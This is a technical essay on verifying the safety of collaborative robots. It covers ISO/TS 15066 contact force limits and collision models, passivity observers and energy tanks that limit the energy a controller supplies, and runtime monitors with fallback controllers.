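In 2016, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for industrial robots that share a workspace with people. It distinguishes transient contact, in which the body part can recoil, from quasi-static contact, in which the robot can clamp the body part against something. The specification generally permits twice as much force in contacts shorter than 0.5 s as in sustained contact, but it allows no such increase for the skull and face. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026) reports that the revised robot standard, ISO 10218-2:2025, adopted the limits for both kinds of contact unchanged.

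To find out how fast a robot may move, the specification uses a simple model of a collision. A robot of mass $m_R$ moves at speed $v$ towards a body part of mass $m_H$ at rest, and a spring of stiffness $k$ between them represents soft tissue. The force peaks when the spring is most compressed. At that moment both masses move at the same speed, which by conservation of momentum is $v_* = m_R v/(m_R + m_H)$. The kinetic energy lost by then is

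$$\tfrac12 m_R v^2 - \tfrac12 (m_R + m_H)v_*^2 = \tfrac12 \mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R m_H}{m_R + m_H}$$

where $\mu$ is called the reduced mass. The spring now holds this energy, and a spring that pushes back with force $F$ holds $F^2/(2k)$. Setting the two equal gives

$$F = v\sqrt{\mu k}, \qquad v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}$$

Earlier derivations assumed a completely inelastic collision, in which the bodies don't bounce apart. Zanella and colleagues show that this assumption is unnecessary, because any rebound comes after the peak.

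Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, take three values for the hand from the specification: a mass of 0.6 kg, a stiffness of 75 N/mm and a force limit of 280 N for short contact. Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024), in *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, give the same mass, from the final draft of the revised ISO standard. They also give an energy limit of 0.49 J for the hand. This is consistent with the other values, since a 75 N/mm spring storing 0.49 J exerts about 271 N, close to the 280 N limit.

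For the 10 kg carriage and a free hand, $\mu = 10 \cdot 0.6/10.6 \approx 0.566$ kg. At 1 m/s, the peak force is

$$F = 1 \cdot \sqrt{0.566 \cdot 75{,}000} \approx 206 \text{ N}$$

This is within the 280 N limit, which the carriage would reach at 1.36 m/s. A heavier carriage would hardly increase the force, because the light hand recoils before much more energy can go into compressing it. A 100 kg carriage would produce about 211 N.

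### A peak between two readings

In this model the force rises and falls like half a sine wave, over a time of

$$T = \pi\sqrt{\mu/k} \approx 8.6 \text{ ms}$$

The carriage's force readings are 10 ms apart. If the collision starts just after one reading, it ends before the next, and both readings are 0 N. With random timing, this happens in about one collision in seven. Only about a quarter of collisions would give a reading within 10% of the peak. The inter-sample bound from the section on finite records does not help here, because the force can change by 75,000 N per second, which allows a peak of 375 N between two readings of zero.

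If the hand bounces off, the carriage loses about 0.11 m/s. Two speed readings can together be off by 0.10 m/s, so a measured drop of 0.11 m/s beyond any commanded braking is barely enough to prove that something pushed the carriage. The peak force can't be worked out from this drop, because in the model the drop is the same for every stiffness $k$, while the peak grows with $\sqrt{k}$. The momentum observer doesn't give the peak either, since with $K = 10$ its estimate would rise to only about 11 N during the 206 N blow.

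An auditor can check the speed before contact much more easily. Suppose the last reading before the collision was 1.00 m/s. As in the braking calculation, the true speed could have reached 1.10 m/s by the time of impact. The formula then gives a force of 227 N, which is below the 280 N limit. The calculated force stays below the limit for any reading up to 1.25 m/s. So if the values for mass and stiffness are right, the auditor can establish that the force stayed within the limit even though the force sensor missed the collision.

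The formula uses the relative speed, though, and the carriage has no sensor for the speed of the hand. Thumm and colleagues assume that a body part approaches a robot at no more than 1.6 m/s. If a hand moving at that speed met a carriage coming towards it at 1 m/s, their relative speed would be 2.6 m/s and the force would be 536 N. Like most work of this kind, their method assumes that people don't actively move into a harmful contact.

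Stopping the robot when it detects contact is too late to reduce this first peak, which comes 4.3 ms after the carriage touches the hand. Thumm and colleagues use this reaction only against clamping, and their version takes up to 100 ms. More frequent force readings would help the auditor more. At 1,000 readings a second, at least one would be within 2% of the peak, if the sensor itself responds quickly enough.

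### When the hand cannot move away

If the hand lies against a table, it can't recoil. Zanella and colleagues represent this case by making $m_H$ infinite, so that $\mu$ equals the full mass of the robot. The carriage at 1 m/s would then hit the hand with 866 N.

| Situation | Force limit | Highest speed of the carriage |
|---|---|---|
| Hand free to recoil | 280 N | 1.36 m/s |
| Hand against a table, limit for short contact | 280 N | 0.32 m/s |
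| Hand against a table, limit for sustained contact | 140 N | 0.16 m/s |

The specification is not entirely clear about which row applies. Kirschner and colleagues found that one passage defines quasi-static contact only by the lack of room to recoil, while another also considers duration. If a robot traps a hand but backs off within half a second, the contact fits neither the quasi-static nor the transient category properly. An engineer who treats this contact as transient and uses the hand's own mass would calculate an allowable speed three to four and a half times that calculated by an engineer who treats the hand as immovable.

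They tested four commercial robots against a device with a spring and a force sensor. Under a 280 N limit, the formula for an immovable hand allowed speeds between 0.28 and 0.40 m/s. The measured peak forces were 289, 316, 368 and 427 N near the centre of the robots' working area, and between 228 and 292 N further out. They didn't test the speeds allowed for a free hand, about 1.25 m/s, because they expected forces above the device's 500 N maximum.

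Using a more accurate value for the robot's mass led to higher peak forces. The specification estimates this mass as half the mass of the moving parts plus the load, which gives 5.5 kg for the Franka Emika arm. The mass a person would feel depends on the arm's posture and the direction of impact, and a detailed model gave 2.9 kg. The lower mass permitted a higher speed, 0.55 m/s instead of 0.40, and the peaks rose to 413 and 347 N. Kirschner and colleagues conclude that the formula isn't suitable for clamped contacts and that engineers should measure the force at each speed and position. This takes about five hours for three contact points and two body parts. Auditing the speed is still useful after that, but the speed limit should come from measurements on the same robot.

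A checker often can't tell from the record which body part was touched or whether it was trapped, so it has to assume the worst case. Zanella and colleagues calculate that the Franka arm would have to stay below about 0.15 m/s if it might hit a face, and below 0.10 m/s if the head might also be trapped. They estimate that a robot able to recognise less sensitive body parts and rule out clamping could often move more than ten times as fast. ISO also has a simpler mode that treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe. The formula gives a force of 306 N for a 20 kg carriage hitting a trapped hand at that speed.

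### Tests of a provably safe robot

Thumm and colleagues, including Matthias Althoff, built a system called SARA shield that adjusts the speed limit to the situation. In every control cycle, it calculates everywhere the robot and each human body part could reach while the robot carries out its next step and then brakes. If the two regions overlap, contact is possible. The system then checks whether the robot could trap the body part against a table, a wall or another part of the robot. It compares the robot's kinetic energy with the limit for that kind of contact, and brakes the robot if the energy is too high.

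The proof of safety requires bounded errors in measuring the person's position, a human speed of at most 1.6 m/s, and a complete map of everything the robot could clamp someone against. It doesn't depend on how the robot's main controller chooses its movements, so the method also works with learned controllers.

To test clamped contacts, the team drove a Schunk arm against a certified measuring device. They tested each combination of four tool shapes and five body-part settings five times, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit. They entered the position of the imaginary body part by hand, so the results support the calculation of a safe speed for a known contact, but not the tracking of real people.

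For free contacts, the arm struck a pendulum, and the team calculated the pendulum's energy from the height of its swing. They used energy limits from 0.1 to 0.7 J and pendulum masses from 1.1 to 6.1 kg. The pendulum's energy always stayed below the limit, but this is limited evidence that the robot's did, because the robot could have had more energy than the swing showed. A pendulum receives all of the robot's energy only in a perfectly elastic collision between suitable masses. At higher speeds, the measured energy was far below the limit, and the team suggests that the contact may not have been elastic.

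The team also measured how much work the robot got done. Cameras recorded six people carrying out five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, next to a stationary robot, and a simulation replayed their movements next to a moving one. With SARA shield, the robot completed 92.6% of the movement it would have made with no safety system. It completed 59.2% with a system that stopped it before any possible contact, and 6.8% with one that stopped it whenever anyone was within 1.17 m of its base. People may behave differently beside a moving robot, but a test with a real moving robot gave similar results, 93.7% with SARA shield and 55.9% with the system that avoided all contact.

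### Pain as a stand-in for injury

None of these tests measured an injury. The ISO limits rest largely on a study at the University of Mainz, in which researchers pressed on 29 places on the bodies of 100 healthy adults until each person began to feel pain. The specification doubles most of these results to set limits for short contacts, then converts those limits into speeds with the spring model. Kirschner and colleagues object that a risk assessment requires knowing how severe an injury could be, which the onset of pain doesn't show.

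Zanella and colleagues reply that pain begins before injury, so a robot that causes no pain should cause no harm either. They also point out that hardly any good data exists on minor injuries, because most injury research uses dead bodies, crash-test dummies and reconstructions of accidents. This is a reasonable case for basing the limits on pain when the contact is blunt.

It is less convincing for sharp objects. Thumm and colleagues cite experiments on tissue in which sharp edges damaged skin at energies within the ISO limits. For a trapped hand, they therefore allow only 0.02 J from an edge, compared with 0.49 J from a blunt surface. At the edge limit, the 10 kg carriage could move no faster than 0.06 m/s. In Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots asked whether a harmless robot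 is still acceptable when it is handling a knife.

Mixing pain and injury data can also produce strange results. For a hand that is free to recoil, Thumm and colleagues allow 2.0 J from a wedge but only 0.49 J from a blunt surface. Although a wedge is no gentler, its limit is higher because it comes from a study of skin injuries, while the blunt limit comes from ISO's pain data.

Test devices add another approximation. DGUV's *guideline for conversion table cobots* (2022), from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the spring in a measuring device sometimes differs in stiffness from the body part it represents. When it does, testers have to convert the measured force.

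A checker can therefore establish from a robot's record that it kept to a speed or force limit, but not whether the limit prevents injury, which is a medical question. Accident reports can help, because a single injury from a contact within the limit would show that the limit is too high for that person and that kind of contact. ISO expects its values to change. Zanella and colleagues also note that a robot that guides a worker's arm all day could strain muscles and joints, and existing standards have no limit for such gradual harm.

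## Limits on the energy a controller supplies

A robot can obey a force limit at every moment and still do harm by adding energy a little at a time. Suppose a robot is steadying a 20 kg load that hangs from a crane, and a fault in its controller makes it push in time with the swing. Each push applies only 10 N over 0.3 m and adds 3 J. If friction removes little of this energy, the load has gained 150 J after 50 pushes and passes its lowest point at almost 4 m/s. A checker could catch the fault much earlier by adding up the energy the robot supplies.

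### Supply and storage

The theory behind such energy accounts is that of dissipative systems, which the control theorist Jan Willems introduced in 1972. In a later tutorial, *Dissipative Dynamical Systems* (2007), he takes a system with state $x$, input $u$ and output $y$, and adds two functions. The supply rate $s(u,y)$ is the rate at which some quantity, such as energy, flows into the system. The storage function $V(x)$ is the amount that the system holds in state $x$. The system is dissipative if there is a $V$ that is never negative and satisfies

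$$V(x(t_2)) - V(x(t_1)) \;\le\; \int_{t_1}^{t_2} s(u,y)\,dt$$

for every run and all times $t_1 < t_2$. In other words, the stored amount never rises by more than the surroundings supply. In an electrical circuit, for example, the supply rate is voltage times current, and the storage is the energy in the capacitors and inductors. The resistors turn the rest into heat.

If $V$ is smooth, we can check this inequality without calculating whole runs. It is enough to show that the rate of change of $V$ never exceeds $s$ for any state and input.

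A system can have many storage functions. Under suitable conditions, they all lie between the most energy anyone could extract from a given state and the least energy anyone must supply to reach it. These two amounts can differ, as in a rechargeable battery, which takes more energy to charge than it gives back. Willems also gives a definition that doesn't mention the state, under which a system is dissipative if there is a limit to how much energy anyone can extract from it.

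The stored quantity can be something other than energy. A vessel that exchanges heat with its surroundings obeys one such inequality for energy and another for entropy, a measure of how far energy has spread out. *Entropy production partially solves the Strawberry Problem*, a proposal published online, describes a different kind of limit, which would keep the entropy an AI system produces per second close to what would arise if the system did nothing. Checking that limit requires estimating what would have happened if the system had done nothing, whereas a limit on supplied energy concerns only the actual run.

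### Measuring at the point of contact

A system is passive if it is dissipative with force times speed as its supply rate. Let $f$ be the force that the surroundings exert on a robot, and $v$ the speed of the contact point in the direction of that force. The product $fv$ is then the power flowing into the robot. Since the stored energy can never be negative, the dissipation inequality gives

$$E(0) + \int_0^t f v \, d\tau \;\ge\; 0$$

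where $E(0)$ is the energy stored at the start. The robot can therefore never have given out more than it started with plus what it has received.

This suits an outside checker because sensors can measure force and speed at the point of contact. The checker can compute the integral without knowing the storage function or how the controller chose its actions, and the only other thing it needs is a bound on $E(0)$.

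For a single run, the inequality is a safety property. Passivity requires it to hold on every run the robot could produce, so observing runs that satisfy it isn't enough to prove passivity.

### The passivity observer

Hannaford and Ryu (2002), in *Time-domain passivity control of haptic interfaces*, turned the inequality into a program that runs alongside the controller. A haptic interface is a motorised handle through which a person feels objects that exist only in a computer. If the simulated object gives back more energy than the person puts in, the handle can start to shake violently. Their passivity observer keeps a running sum of the energy that has gone in:

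$$E_n = \Delta t \sum_{k=1}^{n} f_k v_k$$

A negative sum means that the simulation has generated energy. A second program, the passivity controller, then adds a damping force $\alpha v$ that resists the person's motion, with

$$\alpha = \frac{-E_n}{\Delta t\, v_n^2} \quad \text{if } E_n < 0, \qquad \alpha = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Over one interval, this force absorbs $\alpha v_n^2 \Delta t = -E_n$, which is exactly the surplus.

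The rule works poorly at low speeds. Absorbing 0.1 J within a millisecond requires a damping force of 500 N at 0.2 m/s and 1,000 N at 0.1 m/s. In *Testing Time Domain Passivity Control of Haptic Enabled Systems*, Hannaford, Ryu and colleagues (2002) used an interface that can produce 200 N. On another machine, they saw the controller's output become noisy while the contact point moved slowly along a wall.

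The first test used very stiff simulated blocks (90,000 N/m), which the operator approached at about 0.2 m/s. Without damping, the handle kept bouncing, and the energy sum became more negative with each contact. With damping, the handle settled after about 13 bounces, but the passivity controller did nothing until after the eighth. The early bounces had absorbed energy, and the controller did not act until later bounces had generated more than that amount.

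Hannaford and colleagues removed the credit by resetting the sum to zero whenever the force stayed below 0.2 N for 10 ms, which they took as a sign that the handle was moving freely. The handle then settled after about 8 bounces. With a much higher force threshold and a longer wait, however, the sum never reset, even during contact. With a very low threshold, the sum reset constantly in some settings, and the handle felt sluggish when it should have moved freely. They warn that the rule may not suit every simulated environment.

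The same method worked when one robot arm copied the movements of another. The operator felt the forces on the distant arm, and the observer added up the energy at both ends. Without added damping, contact with a steel wall was stable at 23 mm/s but unstable at 120 mm/s. With damping, the arm settled after about 7 bounces at 120 mm/s.

Credit for energy absorbed earlier is a more serious problem for a safety check than for a haptic handle. Suppose a worker pushes against a robot's brakes for a minute and puts in 100 J, all of which becomes heat. The sum is now +100 J, so the robot could use its motor to give the worker a 100 J shove without making the sum negative. The heat can't be turned back into motion, but the sum counts it the same way as energy the robot has stored.

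Ware, Ye and colleagues, in *Experimental Studies on Improving Safety in Haptic and Teleoperation Systems*, monitor the power output at each moment instead of using the running sum. This reduces the problems with resets and gaps in the data. But power output doesn't prove that a system is generating energy, because a compressed spring also outputs power when it releases its stored energy.

### Energy stored at the start

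Comparing the sum with zero assumes that the system held no energy at the start. This is reasonable for a simulated block, but a 10 kg carriage rolling at 1 m/s starts with $\tfrac12 \cdot 10 \cdot 1^2 = 5$ J. If its motor is off and a buffer stops it, the sum ends at −5 J, even though the controller has supplied no energy.

The checker therefore has to compare the sum with $-E(0)$, which requires an upper bound on $E(0)$. A speed reading of 1.00 m/s means a true speed of at most 1.05 m/s, so the carriage's kinetic energy was at most about 5.5 J. If the carriage has no other store of energy, a sum of −7 J proves that the motor supplied at least 1.5 J. But a compressed spring inside the carriage could also have supplied that energy, and neither a speed sensor nor a force sensor at the front would detect the spring.

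Counting too much as stored energy can also make the rule meaningless. A 100 watt-hour battery holds 360,000 J. If $E(0)$ includes that energy, the robot can swing the crane load violently without breaking the rule. A useful rule counts only mechanical energy, such as the energy of motion, springs and raised weights, and treats the battery as an outside source that the controller draws on.

### What happens between readings

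Sampling can make a perfect spring look as if it generates energy. Suppose someone presses in a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 N/m by 0.05 m at 0.5 m/s, then lets it out at the same speed. The spring takes in $\tfrac12 \cdot 1000 \cdot 0.05^2 = 1.25$ J and gives back the same amount.

Now suppose that the observer samples every 0.01 s and uses the first force reading in each interval. The spring moves 0.005 m per interval. On the way in, the readings are 0, 5, 10 and so on up to 45 N, and on the way out they are 50, 45 and so on down to 5 N:

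| | Sum of the force readings | Energy counted | True energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing in | 225 N | 1.125 J | 1.25 J |
| Letting out | 275 N | 1.375 J | 1.25 J |

The observer calculates that the spring has generated 0.25 J. After ten cycles, the false surplus is 2.5 J. Averaging the first and last force readings in each interval removes the error in this case. Sampling ten times as often instead reduces the error to a tenth.

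But if the spring is simulated, the surplus may be real. A haptic controller typically reads the position, calculates a force and holds it until the next reading. The person's hand then feels exactly the forces in the table, and the simulated spring gives back 0.25 J more than it received. The record can be the same in both cases, so interpreting it requires knowing whether the force changes smoothly between readings or in steps.

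The speed can also change within an interval, but the original observer assumed that it was constant. *Sampled- and continuous-time passivity and stability of virtual environments* (Ryu, Kim and Hannaford, 2004) removed this assumption. If the force is constant during an interval, force times the distance moved gives the exact energy, even if the speed varies.

Calculating energy from distance instead of speed also limits the effect of sensor errors. Suppose the carriage pushes against a wall with a constant force of 20 N. Its speed reading may be off by 0.05 m/s, so the energy sum may drift by 1 J every second, although nothing is moving. The distance between two position readings is off by at most 0.04 m, so the energy calculated from it is off by at most 0.8 J, no matter how long the push lasts.

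### When data can prove that a system is dissipative

For linear systems, a single well-chosen experiment can sometimes prove a dissipation inequality for all runs. Suppose that

$$x_{k+1} = A x_k + B u_k, \qquad y_k = C x_k + D u_k$$

where $x$ has $n$ components and $u$ has $m$, and nobody knows $A$ and $B$. In a linear system, one can scale recorded steps and add them together, and the result is another step that the system could take. If the recorded pairs $(x_k, u_k)$ span all $n+m$ dimensions, every possible step is such a combination.

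It is also enough to look for storage functions of the form $V(x) = x^\top P x$, because a controllable linear system with a quadratic supply rate has one of this form if it has any. (Controllable means that inputs can steer the system to any state.) The test is then to find a matrix $P$, with $V$ never negative, such that

$$V\Big(\sum_k g_k x_{k+1}\Big) - V\Big(\sum_k g_k x_k\Big) \;\le\; s\Big(\sum_k g_k u_k,\; \sum_k g_k y_k\Big)$$

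for all choices of the weights $g_k$. This amounts to a linear matrix inequality, a type of problem that standard software can solve. Koch, Berberich and Allgöwer (2020), in *Provably robust verification of dissipativity properties from data*, show that with exact data the answer is conclusive. If such a $P$ exists and the data span all the dimensions, the system is dissipative. If there is no such $P$, it isn't.

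The input has to vary enough for this to work. A single input signal is persistently exciting of order $L$ if no fixed linear relation holds within every run of $L$ consecutive values. A constant push is persistently exciting only of order 1, because each value equals the one before. Order $n+1$ guarantees that the data span all $n+m$ dimensions, and an input of that order needs at least $(m+1)n + m$ time steps. For a carriage with a position, a speed and one motor, the minimum is five steps.

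An outside checker usually can't measure the whole state, so Koch and colleagues replace it with the last $l$ inputs and outputs. Here $l$ must be at least the system's lag, the number of consecutive outputs needed to determine the state when the inputs are known. The replacement relies on the fundamental lemma, which Willems and three co-authors published in 2005. By this lemma, if the input to a controllable linear system is persistently exciting of order $l+n$, every possible input-output sequence of length $l$ is a linear combination of length-$l$ pieces of the recorded one. With exact data and an input that is persistently exciting of order $n+l+1$, the test is again conclusive.

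Many earlier methods show only that the total supply stays non-negative for a limited number of steps, starting from rest. A controller can pass such a test and still give out energy later. For example, a robot that responds to each push by moving in the opposite direction 100 steps later doesn't move for the first 100 steps, so its total supply is zero and it passes any test of that length. Under a steady push, it then gives out energy at every step. A storage function rules this out because the inequality holds for one step from any state, and adding up the steps extends it to runs of any length.

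*Data-driven dissipativity analysis* (van Waarde, Camlibel and colleagues, 2021) proves that exact measurements of state, input and output can establish dissipativity only if they are rich enough to determine a unique model of the system. The result holds for a broad class of supply rates, including the one for passivity.

### Allowing for noise

With noisy data, many different systems could have produced the same measurements. In *The informativity approach to data-driven analysis and control*, van Waarde, Eising and colleagues (2023) consider a property proven only if every system consistent with the data has it. The three-verdict rule applies the same principle to runs.

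Infinitely many systems are usually consistent with the data, so no one can test them individually. The matrix S-lemma reduces the task to a single calculation. Suppose a system is consistent with the data when a quadratic expression $N$ is non-negative, and satisfies the dissipation inequality when another expression $M$ is non-negative. If $M - \alpha N$ is non-negative everywhere for some number $\alpha \ge 0$, then $M$ is non-negative wherever $N$ is. The lemma shows that the converse also holds if some system makes $N$ strictly positive.

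van Waarde and colleagues combine this with a second result, which swaps the roles of inputs and outputs, to get a test that is both necessary and sufficient. It requires one storage function that works for every consistent system. If the test fails, each of these systems may still be dissipative with a storage function of its own.

Koch, Berberich and Allgöwer (2020), in *Verifying dissipativity properties from noise-corrupted input-state data*, tried an earlier method on a simulated system with four state components, using only six time steps. They calculated the system's shortage of passivity, which is the amount of damping that would make it passive if the input is a force and the output a speed. The true value was 0.83. The method found it exactly from noise-free data and gave a higher, safe estimate from noisy data.

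Their later paper also calculates a system's gain, which limits how large the output can be relative to the input. In a simulated system with a gain of 11.44, the calculated limit was always above the true value. It was generally closer to that value with more data and further from it with more noise.

Koch and colleagues also tested their method on a real pair of water tanks, in which a pump fills the first tank and the first drains into the second. They varied the pump's voltage for 18 seconds and recorded the water levels every 0.4 seconds. The passivity index in the table is negative if the system falls short of passivity, here with the pump voltage as input and the level of the second tank as output:

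| Method | Gain | Passivity index |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model with fitted parameters | 6.85 | −0.515 |
| Linear model fitted directly to the data | 5.20 | −0.588 |
| Guaranteed limits, if the noise is at most 0.008 | At most 7.92 | At least −0.99 |

The first two methods give estimates without a guarantee, and their estimates of the gain differ by more than 20%. The third gives a guarantee, but only if the noise stays within an assumed limit. The calculation found no result for assumed limits of 0.0077 or less, which Koch and colleagues attribute to the data being inconsistent with so little noise. It also found none above about 0.0115, because too many systems were consistent with the data. The data can therefore be used to rule out a noise limit as too low, but not to confirm that 0.008 is high enough.

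Noise is harder to handle when the checker sees only inputs and outputs. In numerical trials, the method worked well when the exact lag was known, but gave no reasonable limits when the assumed lag was too high. This is a serious problem for checking a robot from outside, because the whole robot's lag depends partly on how much memory its controller uses.

### Nonlinear systems

All these tests assume that recorded steps can be added together, which isn't true of nonlinear systems. Suppose a robot's controller yields to gentle pushes but shoves back when the force exceeds 30 N. A tester who never pushes harder than 20 N could record perfectly linear behaviour. The test would then certify the robot as passive for pushes of any size, and the tester could not tell from the data that this was wrong.

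Most real machines are nonlinear. Motors reach their maximum force, joints hit their stops, and friction changes direction with the motion. Even the water tanks are nonlinear, since their outflow depends on the square root of the water level, so Koch and colleagues claim their result only for levels close to those in the experiment. Methods for general nonlinear systems exist, but they need a very large number of recorded runs. Koch and colleagues suggest extending their approach to particular types of nonlinear system, such as those described by polynomials.

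A neural network controller is usually nonlinear, and it may change after the test if it keeps learning. The running sum is more dependable for such controllers because it measures the energy of the current run without assuming that other runs are similar.

### Why passivity, and why it isn't enough

The main argument for making robots passive is that they can then touch any passive object without becoming unstable. At the point of contact, the robot and the object move at the same speed and exert equal and opposite forces, so any energy that leaves one enters the other. If both are passive, their total stored energy can't increase, so no oscillation between them can keep growing.

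For linear robots, the converse also holds. A robot that isn't passive becomes unstable with some passive object, such as a combination of masses and springs. For example, the simulated spring supplies a surplus of 0.25 J per cycle. A damper of 5 N·s/m would absorb that much in the same motion, so the spring behaves as if it had a damper of −5 N·s/m attached. Without friction, the swings of a 10 kg object on this spring would double in size about every three seconds. Friction of more than 5 N·s/m would stop the growth.

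This example also shows why requiring passivity can be too strict. A robot that will only touch objects with plenty of friction may be stable without being passive. When a robot interacts with a person, the person's muscles can also add energy. A passive robot doesn't add to that energy, but passivity no longer guarantees that the two together will settle down.

A stable robot can still be unsafe. The carriage rolling at 1 m/s with its motor off is passive, but it would still hit a trapped hand with a force of 866 N. Passivity limits the total energy a robot can deliver, but not how quickly or over how small an area it delivers it.

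The most obvious objection is that useful robots have to supply energy. Lifting a 5 kg box by one metre takes about 49 J. A robot that starts at rest with no stored energy can't lift the box and remain passive, unless someone else provides the energy.

### Energy tanks

Engineers often deal with this objection by giving the controller an energy budget, called an energy tank. The tank is a number in the control software. It starts at a chosen level $T_0$, falls whenever the motor does work and rises when braking takes energy back:

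$$T_{k+1} = T_k - F_k v_k\,\Delta t$$

Here $F_k$ is the motor force and $v_k$ is the speed. When the tank is empty, the software blocks any force that would add energy. This makes the robot passive, provided $T_0$ is counted as part of the energy stored at the start. The controller can do useful work, but only up to a limit set in advance.

With 5 J in the tank, the motor can't drive a 10 kg carriage faster than 1 m/s from rest on a level rail. If the carriage must not exceed 0.32 m/s, the limit calculated earlier for brief contact with a trapped hand, the tank can hold at most about 0.5 J.

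An auditor can check the budget without access to the tank. At 3.41 s in the record, the carriage had a speed of 0.80 m/s and a commanded acceleration of 2.0 m/s². If friction is negligible and the motor produced the commanded acceleration, it was pushing with 20 N and supplying 16 W. The auditor can add up the energy supplied over the run and compare the total with $T_0$. Sampling errors also affect this total. If the carriage accelerates from rest to 1 m/s at 5 m/s², using the first speed reading in each interval gives 4.75 J instead of 5 J, so the software should keep some energy in reserve.

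The right size for the tank is hard to choose. With 15 N of friction, a carriage would use up 5 J in 33 cm. The software could add the energy lost to friction back to the tank, but if it overestimates the friction, the robot can use more energy than its budget allows. A larger tank avoids running out but offers less protection. A 50 J tank is enough to lift the 5 kg box, but a fault could use the same energy to drive the carriage at more than 3 m/s. Limiting the power as well as the total energy helps, because at 20 W the carriage would need 2.5 seconds to reach that speed, which gives other safety systems time to react.

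A tank works the same way whatever chooses the motor forces, so it can also limit the energy a neural network supplies. Roboticists have combined tanks with controllers trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The energy limit then doesn't depend on how well the training went, though the robot's performance may depend on it. A network trained without a tank has never experienced an empty one. If it trains with a tank, it can learn to finish the task within the energy budget.

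If the software switches the motor off when the tank is empty, a robot halfway through a lift will drop the box. Holding the box in place takes force but does no mechanical work, so a better design blocks only the forces that would lift it further. The robot can then hold the box where it is or lower it slowly, and lowering it puts energy back into the tank.

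## Monitors that hand over to a fallback controller

An energy tank enforces its limit by blocking a push before it happens. Software monitors often wait until a program breaks a rule, then suspend it and raise an error. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, argue that this may be enough for pure software but not for a physical system, because nobody can go back in time and try something else. For the carriage, the monitor has to raise the alarm while there is still room to stop, and a fallback controller then has to brake.

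### Deriving a monitor from a proof

ModelPlex, the technique behind the velocity check $p + Tv^+ > 0$ in the first section, can also check whether the plant behaves as expected. Engineers start with a model $\alpha$ of one control cycle, in which the controller picks any action from a permitted range and the plant then moves according to its equations. With a theorem prover, they show that

$$A \to [\alpha^*]\,S$$

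This means that if the assumptions $A$ hold at the start, every run stays within the safe states $S$, however many cycles it has. The proof uses a condition $J$ that holds at the start, remains true after every cycle and implies $S$. For a carriage moving towards the fence, $J$ could be the braking condition $p + v^2/10 \le 2.00$.

ModelPlex then sets up a formula about two successive sets of measurements, $x$ and $x^+$, which is true if at least one run of the model leads from the first to the second. The theorem prover reduces this formula to plain arithmetic. In a small example from Mitsch and Platzer, a program may either add 1 to $a$ or set $b$ to any number up to 3. The resulting formula is

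$$(a^+ = a+1 \,\wedge\, b^+ = b)\;\vee\;(a^+ = a \,\wedge\, b^+ \le 3)$$

A step from $a=2, b=3$ to $a=3, b=3$ passes, and a step to $a=2, b=4$ fails.

During the run, the monitor only has to evaluate the formula on the measurements. As long as the formula holds, the system has behaved as the model allows, so $J$ still holds and the proof still applies. If the formula fails, the fallback controller takes over, because the proof no longer rules out an accident, even though one may not have been imminent.

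The paper's main example has two aircraft, both flying at speed 1. The controlled aircraft can fly straight or circle, while the other one, the intruder, flies straight. The intruder's position relative to the controlled aircraft is $(x,y)$ and its relative heading is $\theta$. The rule is only that the two are never at the same point. The controller may fly straight if

$$D = x\sin\theta - y(\cos\theta - 1) > 2$$

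As long as both aircraft keep their course and speed, $D$ stays constant and equals their relative speed multiplied by the distance by which they will miss each other. In a head-on encounter, for example, $D = 2y$, so the intruder has to pass more than 1 unit to the side.

The monitor for straight flight therefore checks that $D$ was above 2 and that neither $D$ nor $\theta$ has changed since the last measurement. A similar formula with a different constant covers circling. If $D$ falls from 3.0 to 2.6, the monitor raises an alarm even though 2.6 would still permit straight flight, because straight flight never changes $D$ in the model. The intruder must have turned or changed speed. Checking that a quantity stays constant also avoids solving the equations of motion, which for some systems have no exact solution that a monitor could use.

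### What the fallback can still repair

Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems about what happens after an alarm. The first covers bad control decisions. If the monitor checks a command before it reaches the motors, the fallback can replace a bad command with a permitted one, and $J$ still holds at the end of the cycle.

The second theorem covers departures of the plant from the model, which the monitor can detect only from the next measurements. It guarantees that $J$ would have continued to hold if the fallback had acted from the last state that passed the check, but the system has left that state by the time of the alarm. Suppose someone shoves the carriage at 1.84 m and its speed jumps from 1.0 to 1.3 m/s. The monitor detects the jump at the next reading, but the carriage now needs 0.169 m to stop and has less than 0.16 m left. Engineers can reserve extra stopping distance for such shoves,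 but they have to assume a limit on their strength. The fallback also depends on the plant following the model again from then on, which is likely after a single shove but not if the brake has worn out.

Since no machine matches its model exactly, the monitor needs some tolerance. For disturbances such as slipping wheels, the model allows the actual effect to differ from the commanded one by up to $\Delta$, and the monitor checks whether some effect in that range explains the measurements. For sensor errors, it checks whether some possible true values close to the readings fit the model.

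Finding some suitable true values doesn't show that they are the real ones. The proof therefore requires the controller to choose actions that are safe for all true values compatible with its readings. If a sensor measures the intruder's speed as 1.0 with an error of up to 0.1, the controlled aircraft may fly straight only if this is safe for every speed from 0.9 to 1.1.

A monitor that compares only neighbouring readings can miss a slow drift. After $n$ steps, the true value may have moved $2\Delta(n+1)$ from the model's prediction. With $\Delta = 0.1$, that is 2.2 after ten steps. Mitsch and Platzer therefore also describe a monitor that carries forward the range of values still possible. Suppose the intruder's speed should be constant and the readings are 0.50, 0.60 and 0.75. Each neighbouring pair differs by less than 0.2, so a pairwise monitor accepts them. But the first two readings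 together put the true speed between 0.50 and 0.60, and the third puts it at 0.65 or higher, so the monitor that carries the range forward raises an alarm.

In simulations without sensor errors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With random sensor errors, the monitor for a water tank raised false alarms at 7% of normal steps, and 6% of the steps it accepted were abnormal. A monitor for train control missed no abnormal steps and raised false alarms at 2% of normal steps. Even a 2% rate would be too high for the carriage, which takes a hundred readings a second and would get about two false alarms every second.

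### Simplex and runtime assurance

Monitors usually hand over control using the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001. It combines a high-performance controller that nobody has fully verified, a simpler fallback that engineers trust, and a decision module that switches between them. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond et al., 2021) gives the example of the Boeing 777, which runs a complex controller alongside one based on the control laws of the older 747.

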